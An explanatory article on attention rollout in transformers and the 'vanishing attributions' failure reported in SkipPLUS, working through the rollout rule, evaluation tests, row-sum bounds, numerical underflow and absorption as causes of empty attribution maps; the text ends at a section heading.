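# Vanishing attributions in attention rollout: why multiplying layer maps can leave an empty explanation

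## What is attention rollout, and why does it multiply across layers?

Attention rollout is a method for explaining the output of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models and many image classifiers. It scores how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The method needs only the attention weights, which the network already computes. It builds one table of weights per layer and multiplies the tables together. Other researchers have since multiplied different tables in the same way. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) reported that on image models some of these products are almost entirely zero, a failure they named the vanishing attributions problem.

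Scores of this kind are attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. They distinguish it from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. For an image classifier, a token attribution is a coarse heat map with one number per image patch.

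### Tokens, attention and the residual connection

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one per token. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies the same design to images by treating square patches as tokens. An image of W by H pixels cut into patches of P by P pixels yields WH/P² tokens (*Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?*, 2026). A 224 by 224 pixel image therefore has 196 tokens with 16-pixel patches, in a 14 by 14 grid, and 784 with 8-pixel patches.

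A classifier also needs a single vector to read its answer from, so ViT adds an extra token, the CLS token. This token corresponds to no patch, and the network learns its starting vector in training. After the last layer, the classifier reads only the CLS vector, so explaining the classification means explaining what ended up in that vector.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The raw score for tokens i and j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. Softmax then turns token i's raw scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for token i form row i of the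 attention matrix A. Because exponentials are positive and each is divided by their sum, A has no negative entries and each row sums to one. Such a matrix is called row-stochastic. Entry (i, j) is the weight of token j's value vector in the weighted average that token i receives, and "token i attends to token j" means that this weight is large.

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own matrix. Rollout usually averages these matrices, and the result is still row-stochastic. Abnar and Zuidema averaged them for simplicity. They also warned that following a single head through the whole network would wrongly assume that heads never exchange information, because the feed-forward part of each layer combines their outputs.

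The network adds each layer's output to the token's existing vector, so X becomes X + Layer(X). Because of this residual connection, position 17 in the tenth layer still carries information from patch 17.

### Why one layer's weights do not point at the input

Attention weights refer to input tokens in the first layer, but to mixtures of tokens from the second layer on. After one round of attention, the vector at the position of patch 5 already contains a bit of every patch that patch 5 attended to, and each further layer blends it again. A large weight on position 5 in the tenth layer is therefore a large weight on that mixture, not necessarily on patch 5. People still read single layers as heat maps. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), for example, describes how to reshape the CLS row of one attention matrix into the grid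 of the image. Such a map explains the input only to the extent that each position still represents its own patch.

Abnar and Zuidema tested how far that assumption holds in a small text model. They trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural, and it reached 96% accuracy. They measured each word's importance by "blank-out", which replaces the word with an unknown-word marker and records how far the probability of the correct answer moves. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the CLS token's attention weights across 2,000 test sentences. The correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer and 0.10 in the second, fell slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and recovered only to 0.29 in the sixth. The correlation for rollout started at 0.32 and rose with every layer, to 0.71.

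The gap is large, but this is one task and one small model, and the correlations varied a lot from sentence to sentence (a standard deviation of about 0.25 for rollout and up to 0.5 for raw attention). On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on 100 sentences of sentiment analysis with input gradients as the reference, the last-layer correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, which makes both close to useless. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), added that the original evaluation had no benchmark that measured token importance independently of the network, and that it compared rollout only with raw attention. The case for rollout has always rested more on the argument about mixing than on these measurements.

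### The rollout rule

That argument starts from the residual connection. Suppose that attention alone moved the vectors. The vectors V of the next layer would then be V + AV, or (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that it passes each token on unchanged. The rows of I + A sum to two. Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to bring them back to one. Mehri and colleagues write the resulting rule compactly, and with layers counted from zero and A(l) for the attention matrix of layer l it reads:

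R(0) = I

R(l+1) = (0.5 I + 0.5 A(l)) R(l)

R(l) is the rolled-out map after l layers. Its entry (i, j) is the share of input token j in position i.

Multiplication comes in because Abnar and Zuidema treat the weights as proportions. If the CLS token takes 30% of its content from position 5, and position 5 took 20% of its own content from patch 9 one layer earlier, then 6% of the CLS token came from patch 9 by that route. Weights multiply along a route. There are other routes from patch 9 to the CLS token, through other positions, and their contributions add up. Matrix multiplication does both at once, since each entry of a product is a sum, over all intermediate positions, of products of weights. In a ViT with 12 layers and 197 tokens, about 10²⁵ routes lead from any one patch to the final CLS token, and eleven matrix multiplications cover all of them. (The same paper proposed a second way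 of combining the weights, attention flow, in which a route counts for as much as its weakest link.)

A network with three tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. The table gives each token's attention weights on CLS, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order, before and after averaging with the identity matrix.

| Layer and token | Attention weights | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
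| First layer, CLS | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| First layer, patch 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| First layer, patch 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
| Second layer, CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Second layer, patch 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Second layer, patch 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

The second layer stands on the left of the product, because it acts on what the first layer has produced. The CLS row of the result is therefore a weighted sum of the three averaged rows of the first layer, with the averaged CLS row of the second layer supplying the weights:

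0.6 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) = (0.41, 0.25, 0.34)

The row sums to one, as do the product's other two rows, (0.21, 0.45, 0.34) for patch 1 and (0.23, 0.15, 0.62) for patch 2. The explanation leaves out the CLS token's weight on itself, 0.41, and assigns 0.25 to patch 1 and 0.34 to patch 2. Raw attention in the second layer would have ranked patch 1 far ahead, at 0.6 against 0.2. Rollout reverses the order because the first layer had already mixed a good deal of patch 2 into both the CLS token and the position of patch 1.

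Current practice follows the same procedure. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) averages 12 heads, adds the identity, rescales the rows, multiplies the layer maps from first to last, and takes the CLS row. It then arranges that row on the 14 by 14 grid, enlarges it to the size of the image, and stretches the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The stretching makes the picture readable but discards the absolute size of the scores.

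Some networks have no CLS row to read. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a 12-layer ViT but leaves out Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that computes attention inside local windows and classifies from the average of its final tokens. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, used models for tabular data that also average their final tokens, and scored each input by the sum of its column in the rolled-out matrix.

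The rule also drops the matrices that transform the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward part of the layer, because it writes the next layer as (I + A)V. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, and do not call it a faithful attribution. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, makes the same reservation and adds that the equal split between identity and attention is also a modelling choice. DINOv2, a widely used family of vision transformers, multiplies the output of each branch by learned factors before adding it to the residual stream, so its true split is not equal.

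### Rolling out other layer maps

Those omissions gave researchers a reason to replace the attention matrix with something that accounts for more of the layer. Mehri and colleagues observe that rollout can use any attribution method, not just attention weights, if it produces a layer map for each layer, meaning a square matrix of contributions from every token to every token. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, for example, compute a relevance score for each attention head, combine it with gradients, and remove the negative contributions before combining the layers.

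Softmax makes attention weights non-negative and makes each row sum to one. A general layer map has neither property unless its designers build it in. Mehri and colleagues state the general rule as normalising each layer map so that its rows sum to one, then averaging it with the identity matrix I, as in the original rollout. They add that some methods skip the normalisation, the 0.5 I term, or both.

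Leaving out the halving step in attention rollout can be harmless. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) adds the identity to the attention matrix but doesn't halve the sum, so each layer's rows sum to two. The paper's models have two layers, so the rows of the product sum to four. Every score is four times what the original rule would give, and the ranking of the tokens is the same. When the layer maps are not row-stochastic to begin with, there is no such fixed factor to divide out.

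### How researchers score an attribution map

Nobody knows the true contribution of each patch, so researchers test attribution maps indirectly. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes the two most common tests, both of which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018. The deletion test masks the regions of the image one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, until the whole image is masked. After each step, it runs the model again and records the probability of the class that the model first predicted. If the map gives high scores to the regions the model relies on, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

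Mehri and colleagues run both tests on vision transformers and track the model's accuracy and the probability of the target class. They remove the masked patches from the input instead of painting over them. When patches are painted over, a drop in probability may partly reflect how unusual the image has become. Gomez and colleagues found, for one convolutional network and 100 images, that masking 40% of the image was enough to move the network's internal representations far from those of ordinary test images.

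The third measure, segmentation average precision, compares the map with a human-drawn outline of the object. To compute it, we rank the pixels from highest to lowest score. At each object pixel, we record the precision, which is the fraction of pixels so far that lie on the object, and then average these values. If four pixels are ranked object, background, object, background, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Mehri and colleagues take their outlines from ImageNet-S, a dataset covering 919 object classes, and sample 5,000 images. They concede that the measure lacks a strong theoretical justification and treat it as a sanity check. That seems right, since a model may well recognise a boat by the water around it.

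All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. In the formal account of insertion in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the ranking alone determines which pixels are restored at each step. Gomez and colleagues sharpened a single heat map by multiplying its values by increasingly large coefficients and applying softmax. The four versions they print look very different but have identical deletion and insertion scores. Average precision also depends only on the order, because it starts by sorting the scores.

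Multiplying many layer maps can make the scores very small without leaving the map empty. Dividing the worked example's scores of 0.25 and 0.34 by a billion still leaves patch 2 first in every test. A map loses its ranking when scores that should differ become equal, most clearly when many patches score exactly zero. The order among those patches then depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

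## What was observed, and on which models?

The evidence for vanishing attributions comes almost entirely from one paragraph of *SkipPLUS* and its accompanying images. Mehri and colleagues wanted to know whether attribution methods built for text transformers also work on image classifiers. The text methods performed worse than GenAtt, which they treat as the previous state of the art for vision transformers. The paragraph on vanishing attributions partly explains why, and leads into the remedy that the paper is named after.

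ALTI and GlobEnc, two of the text methods, date from 2022. They build their layer maps from the vectors that attention moves between tokens, whereas attention rollout uses only the weights. ALTI applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. GlobEnc has no ReLU and takes the layer's normalisation steps into account. GenAtt, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output for a chosen class is to that weight. All three methods combine their layer maps by rollout.

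### The models, the images and the tests

Mehri and colleagues ran the methods on three classifiers. The first, EVA Large, has 24 layers and 14-pixel patches, and was among the most accurate vision transformers in timm, a public library of image models. EVA2 and EVA Giant were more accurate, but the team's copy of the library did not support them, and the Giant versions exceeded their computing budget. The second, ViT Base, has 12 layers and 8-pixel patches, and they chose it to differ as much as possible from EVA Large in size and patch size. The third is another ViT Base with 16-pixel patches, which classifies bone X-rays from the MURA dataset as normal or abnormal.

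The deletion and insertion tests used 5,000 random images from the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 2,000 X-rays from the training set of MURA. The X-ray model may therefore already have learned from the X-rays it was tested on. In the segmentation test on ImageNet-S, if an image had several outlined objects, the class to explain was the one with the largest area. The X-ray model has no segmentation score.

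Deletion and insertion each yield an accuracy score and a probability score. The probability score for deletion is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a given percentage k, it is the average drop in the class probability when the top-scoring k% of patches are gone:

AOPC(k) = average over all images of [p(class | full image) − p(class | image without its top k% of patches)]

The authors remove patches instead of painting them black, and keep the position codes of the remaining ones. They give three reasons: blackened patches may make the image unnatural, a patch that is already dark loses little when painted black, and the model may still use a blackened patch's position as a scratchpad for its computations.

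The explanations targeted the true class of each image, even when the model predicted a different one. This affects GenAtt, whose gradients depend on the class, but not ALTI or GlobEnc, which produce the same map for every class.

### Which methods failed on which models

| Method | ViT Base (8-pixel patches) | EVA Large (14-pixel patches) | ViT Base for X-rays (16-pixel patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
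| ALTI with rollout | Almost all-zero maps, scores below a random ranking | Competitive scores | Not stated |
| GlobEnc with rollout | No vanishing | Vanishing | Not stated |
| GenAtt | No vanishing | No vanishing | No vanishing |

ALTI's maps vanish on ViT Base but not on EVA Large, and GlobEnc's maps vanish on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. Checking either method on only one of these models would therefore mislead a user about how it behaves on the other model. The authors add that other rollout-based methods never showed the problem, but they name only GenAtt. The remark presumably also covers the original attention rollout and two variants built on attention gradients, which appear in their charts.

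GenAtt avoids this problem, but according to the same paper, it performs worse on EVA Large than baselines such as GradCAM, an older technique developed for convolutional networks.

### How good the evidence is for each entry

ALTI on ViT Base is the best-documented case, with both pictures and scores. The published paper shows ALTI's maps for five images. The appendix, in the copy that Cardiff University hosts, extends this to 40 images, which Mehri and colleagues say they selected at random. ALTI's test scores are worse than those of a random ranking of the patches.

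The tests depend only on the order in which a map ranks the patches, so ALTI must have ranked them badly to score below the random baseline. The large number of patches tied at zero may be part of the cause, but if the sorting routine broke ties at random, the map should do about as well as the baseline. Either the routine put tied patches in some systematic order, such as row by row from the top left, or the few nonzero scores were on the wrong patches. The paper does not establish which. It also does not report on which of the five measures ALTI fell below random, or by how much, because the results appear as radar charts that print numbers on the axes but not for the individual methods.

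For GlobEnc on EVA Large, the authors' only evidence is pictures, again 40 randomly selected images. They do not claim that it scored below random. The captions give no colour scale, so a map that looks black could still hold tiny but distinct scores. GlobEnc has no ReLU and therefore no obvious source of exact zeros, so its maps on EVA Large may be faint rather than empty. The authors show no example maps for the X-ray model, so only their own statement supports the claim that GenAtt works there without vanishing.

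*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), a follow-up by three of the four authors, gives scores in a table for a ViT Base tested on 1,000 ImageNet images. On its accuracy-based deletion score, where higher is better, a random ranking gets 26.5, attention rollout 35.4, the last layer's raw attention 44.6 and GenAtt 58.2. Attention rollout's rows always sum to one, so they cannot be all zero, yet it scores nearly 23 points below GenAtt. A poor score is therefore not evidence that a map has vanished. The paper does not retest ALTI and GlobEnc, the two methods that failed.

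### The authors' explanation

Mehri and colleagues attribute the problem to the "multiplication of small numbers in each layer", which leaves values near zero in the final map. For ALTI, they also blame the ReLU in its layer maps, which they say often interacts badly with the multiplication. They give no specific cause for GlobEnc's failure on EVA Large.

They also write that vanishing attributions "partially" explain why the text methods did badly, and their results for DecompX support that qualifier. DecompX, a 2023 successor to GlobEnc and ALTI, splits each token's vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through the network. It has no layer maps to multiply, yet it too could not compete with GenAtt. They blame noise from the first layers, since DecompX improves considerably when it starts at a later layer. Their remedy, adding up the maps obtained from different starting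 layers, helps DecompX as well as the rollout-based methods. Its success is weak evidence that vanishing attributions were the problem, because it would help against noisy early layers even if nothing had vanished.

A ReLU in the layer map is not enough to cause the failure. According to the formula in the appendix, GenAtt also applies one, to the attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and it showed no vanishing on any model. ALTI does well on EVA Large, where it applies the same ReLU through twice as many layers as on ViT Base. Depth does not explain the pattern either. If the failure came only from multiplying small numbers, it should be worse with 24 layers than with 12, which is true for GlobEnc but not for ALTI.

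The ReLU explanation could still hold if far more of ALTI's entries fall below zero on ViT Base than on EVA Large. This is plausible and easy to check by counting the zeros in each layer map, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

Small products do not always leave a map empty. With two layers, the original rollout rule expands to 0.25 (I + A(1) + A(2) + A(2)A(1)), where A(1) and A(2) are the attention matrices and only the last term is a product of attention weights. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) examined these terms in a two-layer transformer for the game Pac-Man. The product term contributed only a small proportion of the CLS token's scores in every sample, and dropping it left the scores almost unchanged. The explanation came from the single-layer terms, A(1) and A(2), which are present only because rollout adds the identity matrix. A method that omits the identity matrix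 has only the product term. Mehri and colleagues do not say which methods omit it.

### What the paper did not measure

The study has no experiment that isolates a cause. The two ImageNet models differ in depth, width, patch size and pretraining. This suits the study's main purpose of showing that its remedy works on dissimilar models, but no difference between their results can be traced to any one property. The X-ray model might have helped because it is the same size as the other ViT Base, but the paper does not report whether ALTI or GlobEnc attributions vanished on it.

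The paper also reports no values from the product of layer maps, such as the typical size of an entry after each layer, the row sums, or the share of final scores that are exactly zero. A reader could tell from the row sums whether the total attribution had shrunk or only spread over many patches. A layer-by-layer record would show whether the map fades gradually, as repeated multiplication by small numbers suggests, or collapses at one layer.

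The most direct experiment would be to run ALTI on ViT Base with and without its ReLU, changing nothing else. Another would be to vary the length of the product within one model by applying rollout to only the last three, six or nine layers. The appendix varies the starting layer in steps of two, but only for DecompX and a gradient method, neither of which uses rollout.

### Later uses of the term

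*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) cites *SkipPLUS* for the statement that rollout can give inaccurate results because of the "vanishing attribution problem", and uses this to argue for its own method, which needs no aggregation across layers. *SkipPLUS* tested only image classifiers, whereas *NormXLogit* uses the language models Llama 2, DeBERTa and BERT. *NormXLogit* compares the faithfulness of its method with that of three gradient-based methods and DecompX, but not with that of any rollout-based method, so it does not test whether the claim holds for language models.

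For BERT, some evidence suggests that rollout does not leave an empty explanation. *GlobEnc* (2022), which introduced the method, compared single-layer maps and rolled-out maps with gradient-based saliency scores. Rollout raised the correlation with those scores, especially in the deeper layers, where a vanishing product should do the most damage. A map that had lost its ranking could not have produced that result. The attribution scores may still have become very small, since correlation does not depend on their absolute size.

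Pilehvar co-wrote *SkipPLUS*, *LibraGrad*, *NormXLogit*, *GlobEnc* and the DecompX paper, and Fayyaz co-wrote three of them. In *SkipPLUS*, the two reported a failure of their own earlier method. They had no incentive to exaggerate their own method's failure, but the paper also promoted a replacement for rollout, which may have given them one.

*LibraGrad* also describes vanishing attributions, but they arise within a single operation rather than from multiplying maps across layers. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient multiplied by the input therefore sums to nearly zero.

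A few searches found no independent replication. Cui and Fan (2026) cite *SkipPLUS* for its version of the rollout rule in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, a critique of GenAtt (also called GAE). They also argue that deletion tests are unreliable in general, because removing part of an input destroys its relations to the rest. If they are right, even ALTI's below-random scores call for some caution.

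Other papers report the opposite problem. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) says that rollout produces dense, diffuse maps for language models, in which the important tokens are hard to find. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) studied a network that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest attention connections in each layer, setting the rest to zero. After rollout, many of the excluded connections had non-zero weights again because information had passed between those tokens through intermediate ones. These connections made up about 48% of the weight between different tokens.

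A zero in one layer map does not by itself produce a zero in the final map. When no entry is negative, a patch scores exactly zero only if every route from it to the CLS token passes through a zero, or if the product becomes too small for the computer to store.

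## When does a product of layer maps shrink to zero?

If no layer map has negative entries, their product shrinks when the row sums stay below one. Small individual entries are not enough to make it shrink. This is elementary algebra, not a published finding. Mehri and colleagues attribute the shrinking to the multiplication of small numbers but give no derivation. Here, a layer map is the whole matrix that enters the product, including the identity term if the method adds one. The row sum of token i is the total of row i, which is everything token i receives from all tokens in that layer.

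### How row sums limit the total

Take two layers, M(1) and, above it, M(2). The CLS row of the product M(2)M(1) is a weighted sum of the rows of M(1), and the CLS row of M(2) supplies the weights. The total of the resulting row is therefore the same weighted sum of M(1)'s row sums. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the row sums of M(1) are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The total is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.41

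The weights add up to 0.6. If all row sums of M(1) were as small as the smallest, the total would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If they were all as large as the largest, it would be 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The true total must lie between the two, because no weight is negative. The same step works for each further layer. With s(l) for the smallest row sum in layer l and g(l) for the greatest, every row total of the full product satisfies

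s(1) × s(2) × … × s(L) ≤ row total ≤ g(1) × g(2) × … × g(L)

If every row sum in the network has the same value, the two bounds coincide and give the exact total:

| Every row sum | Total after 12 layers | Total after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 0.00000006 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

In the original attention rollout, each row of a layer map sums to one, so each row of the product also sums to one, however many layers the model has. *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based variant, writes the original method without halving each layer map, so the row sums double with every layer.

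In real layer maps, row sums usually differ from token to token, so the bounds on the total can be far apart. If the row sums range from 0.6 to 1.1 in each of 12 layers, the total could be anywhere from 0.002 to 3.1. A single row of zeros in any layer makes the lower bound zero, even if that row has no effect on the CLS token.

The exact total can be computed by working down from the last layer, starting with the sum of its CLS row. Each lower layer multiplies the running total by a weighted average of its own row sums, where each token's weight is the score it has received from the layers above. In the two-layer example, the weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give an average row sum of 0.41 / 0.6 ≈ 0.68, so M(1) keeps about 68% of the total. The total approaches zero with depth if these averages stay below one by some fixed margin. Printing them would provide the layer-by-layer record that *SkipPLUS*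 lacks.

### Why small entries can have a large sum

Rollout multiplies the weights along each route through the layers, then adds up the routes. The weight of a single route falls quickly with depth, but if the row sums are one, the growing number of routes offsets this, so multiplying small numbers is not enough to make the product shrink to zero.

Uniform attention shows this most clearly. Suppose that a model has 200 tokens and that every token attends equally to all of them, so that every attention weight is 1/200, or 0.005. Multiply 12 such matrices without any identity term. A route through 12 layers then has a weight of 0.005¹², about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸. But 200¹¹ routes, about 2 × 10²⁵, connect any given input token to the final CLS token, and together they contribute

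200¹¹ × (1/200)¹² = 1/200 = 0.005

Every entry of the product is 0.005 after one layer, and would still be 0.005 after 12 layers or a thousand. If the method averages each matrix with the identity, as the original rule does, a patch's score rises with depth, from 0.0025 after one layer to almost 0.005 after 12.

The entries are small because there are many tokens. In ViT Base with 8-pixel patches, the scores for the 784 patches and the CLS token sum to one, so the average score is 0.0013 at any depth.

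*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, describes rollout as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. A walker starts at the CLS token in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time, choosing the next token with the probabilities in the current token's row. A patch's score is the probability that the walk ends there. If each row sums to one, every walk ends at some token, so the probabilities over all tokens add up to one. If each row sums to 0.5, the walker has a 50% chance of disappearing at each layer, and on average only one walk in 4,096 gets through a 12-layer model.

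The explanation in *SkipPLUS* can apply only if a method skips row normalisation or cannot apply it because a row consists only of zeros and has no sum to divide by. A method that normalises every row of its non-negative maps, as the paper's general rule requires, keeps its total. Its maps can look empty only because most of the total has gone to a few tokens or because the picture hides the scores. *SkipPLUS* does not say whether ALTI or GlobEnc skipped the normalisation in the experiments.

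The bounds do not hold for maps with negative entries. Contributions along different routes can then cancel, and a total near zero may hide large positive and negative scores.

### When shrinking changes the ranking

Even a total near zero may leave the explanation intact. To see when it does, split each layer map into its row sums and its shares:

M = DP

The matrix M equals DP, where D is the diagonal matrix of M's row sums and P is the row-stochastic matrix obtained by dividing each row of M by its sum. For example, the row (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) has a sum of 0.5, which goes in D, and shares of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which go in P. If a row of M is all zeros, its sum is zero, and its shares can be any nonnegative numbers that add up to 1.

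If all row sums within a layer are equal, D only multiplies the whole map by one number. The numbers from all layers can then move to the front of the product:

M(L) … M(1) = d(L) × … × d(1) × P(L) … P(1)

If the rows within each layer map have equal sums, the product is an ordinary row-stochastic rollout multiplied by a constant, even if the sums differ between layers. In the three-token example from the original rollout rule, halving both layer maps reduces patch 1's attribution from 0.25 to 0.0625 and patch 2's from 0.34 to 0.085, so patch 2 still ranks first.

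Deletion, insertion and average precision use only the order of the scores, so uniform shrinking does not affect them, at least in exact arithmetic. It therefore cannot turn a good map into one that scores below a random ranking. Something else must cause, or help cause, ALTI's below-random scores on ViT Base.

Unequal row sums are one candidate. A token with a small row sum passes on less of whatever it receives from above, so every route through it loses weight relative to the others. In the same three-token example, the CLS row of the second layer gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the rows of CLS, patch 1 and patch 2 in the first layer. Suppose that the first layer's CLS row now sums to 0.1 instead of one, with its shares unchanged:

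0.6 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) = (0.086, 0.196, 0.178)

Patch 1 now ranks first, at 0.196 against 0.178. The ranking has changed even though the total has fallen only to 0.46 and the map would look far from empty. The maps with row sums of 0.5 shrink to a total of 0.00000006 after 24 layers but keep their ranking. The size of the total is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the shrinking has done.

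The effect of unequal row sums also depends on the layer. In the last layer, they cannot change the patches' relative scores, because the explanation uses only that layer's CLS row and the row's sum multiplies every score equally. In lower layers, they matter more the more the tokens differ in which patches they trace back to. If all tokens in a layer trace back to the same patches in the same proportions, reducing one token's contribution makes the map fainter without reordering it. Products of many row-stochastic maps tend towards this state, known as row convergence. Unequal row sums therefore have the most scope to change the ranking near the input, where each position still mostly represents its own patch.

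A changed ranking isn't necessarily worse. Discounting a token's routes is right if its row sum is small because the token took little from the input in that layer, but wrong if the sum is small only because of the units in which the method measures contributions.

### When scale alone does harm

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a number that is too small becomes exactly zero, which is called underflow. In half precision, the standard 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A score that starts at 1 and shrinks to a tenth of its value at each layer is 0.0000001 after seven layers, which the format can still represent roughly, but it rounds to zero after eight.

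Scores can tie even before they reach zero, because close to zero the format can store only whole multiples of its smallest number. Scores of 0.00000005 and 0.000000068, which have nearly the same ratio as 0.25 and 0.34, both round to 0.00000006, so their order is lost.

If each row sums to 0.5, the total after 24 layers equals the smallest positive number that half precision can hold, so when hundreds of patches share it about equally, each patch's score rounds to zero. After 12 layers, the total is 0.00024, which gives an average score of 0.0000003 in a model with 785 tokens. That average is only about five times the smallest positive number, so many patches with different true scores round to the same value.

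The usual 32-bit format can represent far smaller numbers, down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a score that shrinks to a tenth of its value at each layer reaches zero only after 46 layers. To reach zero within 24 layers, a score would have to shrink to about 1.3% of its previous value at every layer, and within 12 layers to about 0.02%. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but stores fewer digits, so it rounds close scores to the same value but is less likely to round small ones to zero.

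Mehri and colleagues do not state which number format they used. If they used 32-bit numbers, underflow is unlikely to explain ALTI's zeros on a 12-layer model. Repeating the multiplication in a format with a wider range would show whether underflow caused them, because any zeros due to underflow would become small positive numbers.

A picture can also look empty when the scores are correct. A greyscale image has 256 brightness levels, so if black stands for 0 and white for 1, every score below about 0.002 comes out black. In ViT Base with 8-pixel patches, the average score is 0.0013 even when the total is one, so uniform attention would produce an entirely black picture although nothing has shrunk. A fixed scale chosen to suit one model can also hide the maps of a model with more patches.

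Stretching the colours separately for each map avoids this, but it makes a map whose attributions have shrunk look the same as one whose attributions sum to 1. A viewer therefore needs the total as well as the picture to tell whether attributions have vanished.

### Three failures that look like an empty map

A dark map can result from a shrinking total score, from exact zeros, or from a few tokens that hold almost all of the score. The table shows how to tell these causes apart. The total includes the CLS token's score for itself, which the map doesn't show.

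| Failure | Total of the CLS row | Exact zeros | Ranking of the patches | After stretching the colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking total | Near zero | None before underflow | Intact if row sums are equal within each layer | The pattern reappears |
| Exact zeros | Can have any value | Many | Lost among the patches at zero | Those patches stay black |
| CLS token absorbs the score | Can still be one | None needed | Can survive | The pattern reappears |
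| A few patches absorb the score | Can still be one | None needed | Can survive | The other patches stay dark |

Patches can score exactly zero even when the map's total has not shrunk, for instance when a ReLU sets entries in the layer maps to zero. Ten patches can share a total of one while the other 774 score exactly zero. Normalising the final map leaves these zeros unchanged, because any multiple of zero is zero.

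Absorption can happen even in the original attention rollout. Suppose every token in a ViT, including the CLS token, puts 99% of its attention on the CLS token in every layer. After 12 layers, the CLS token has about 99% of the total, and 784 patches share the remaining 1%, or 0.000013 each on average. Once the CLS token's score is left out, stretching the colour scale makes any remaining differences between the patches visible. If a single patch holds the 99% instead, stretching does little, because that patch sets the top of the scale. A logarithmic colour scale, on which equal steps stand for equal ratios, would still show the other patches.

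Abnar and Zuidema warned of a related bias in decoders, the transformers that generate text. There, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so attention favours the beginning of the text and rollout inherits that bias. A three-token example shows how strong the effect can become. Let each token attend equally to all the tokens it can see, and average with the identity as usual:

| Token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
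|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

After one layer, 17% of token 3's total goes to token 1. After 12 identical layers, 94% goes to token 1, 5% to token 2 and less than 1% to token 3 itself. In the random walk, the walker can enter token 1 but never leave it. The row still sums to one, and no attention weight favored token 1. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting the weights for how many tokens each position can see before applying rollout to a decoder. An image classifier doesn't restrict which tokens each position can see, so the CLS token or a patch can absorb the score only if the other tokens attend to it strongly.

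ALTI's failure on ViT Base is easier to narrow down than GlobEnc's on EVA Large. ALTI scored below random, so uniform shrinking can't be the whole explanation unless underflow had already created ties. Exact zeros fit the pictures, and unequal row sums could have distorted the ranking of the patches with nonzero scores. For GlobEnc, the pictures alone are compatible with a shrinking total, absorption by a few tokens, or an unsuitable colour scale. The total of the CLS row would distinguish a shrinking total from the other two.

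## How does ReLU turn weak contributions into exact zeros?

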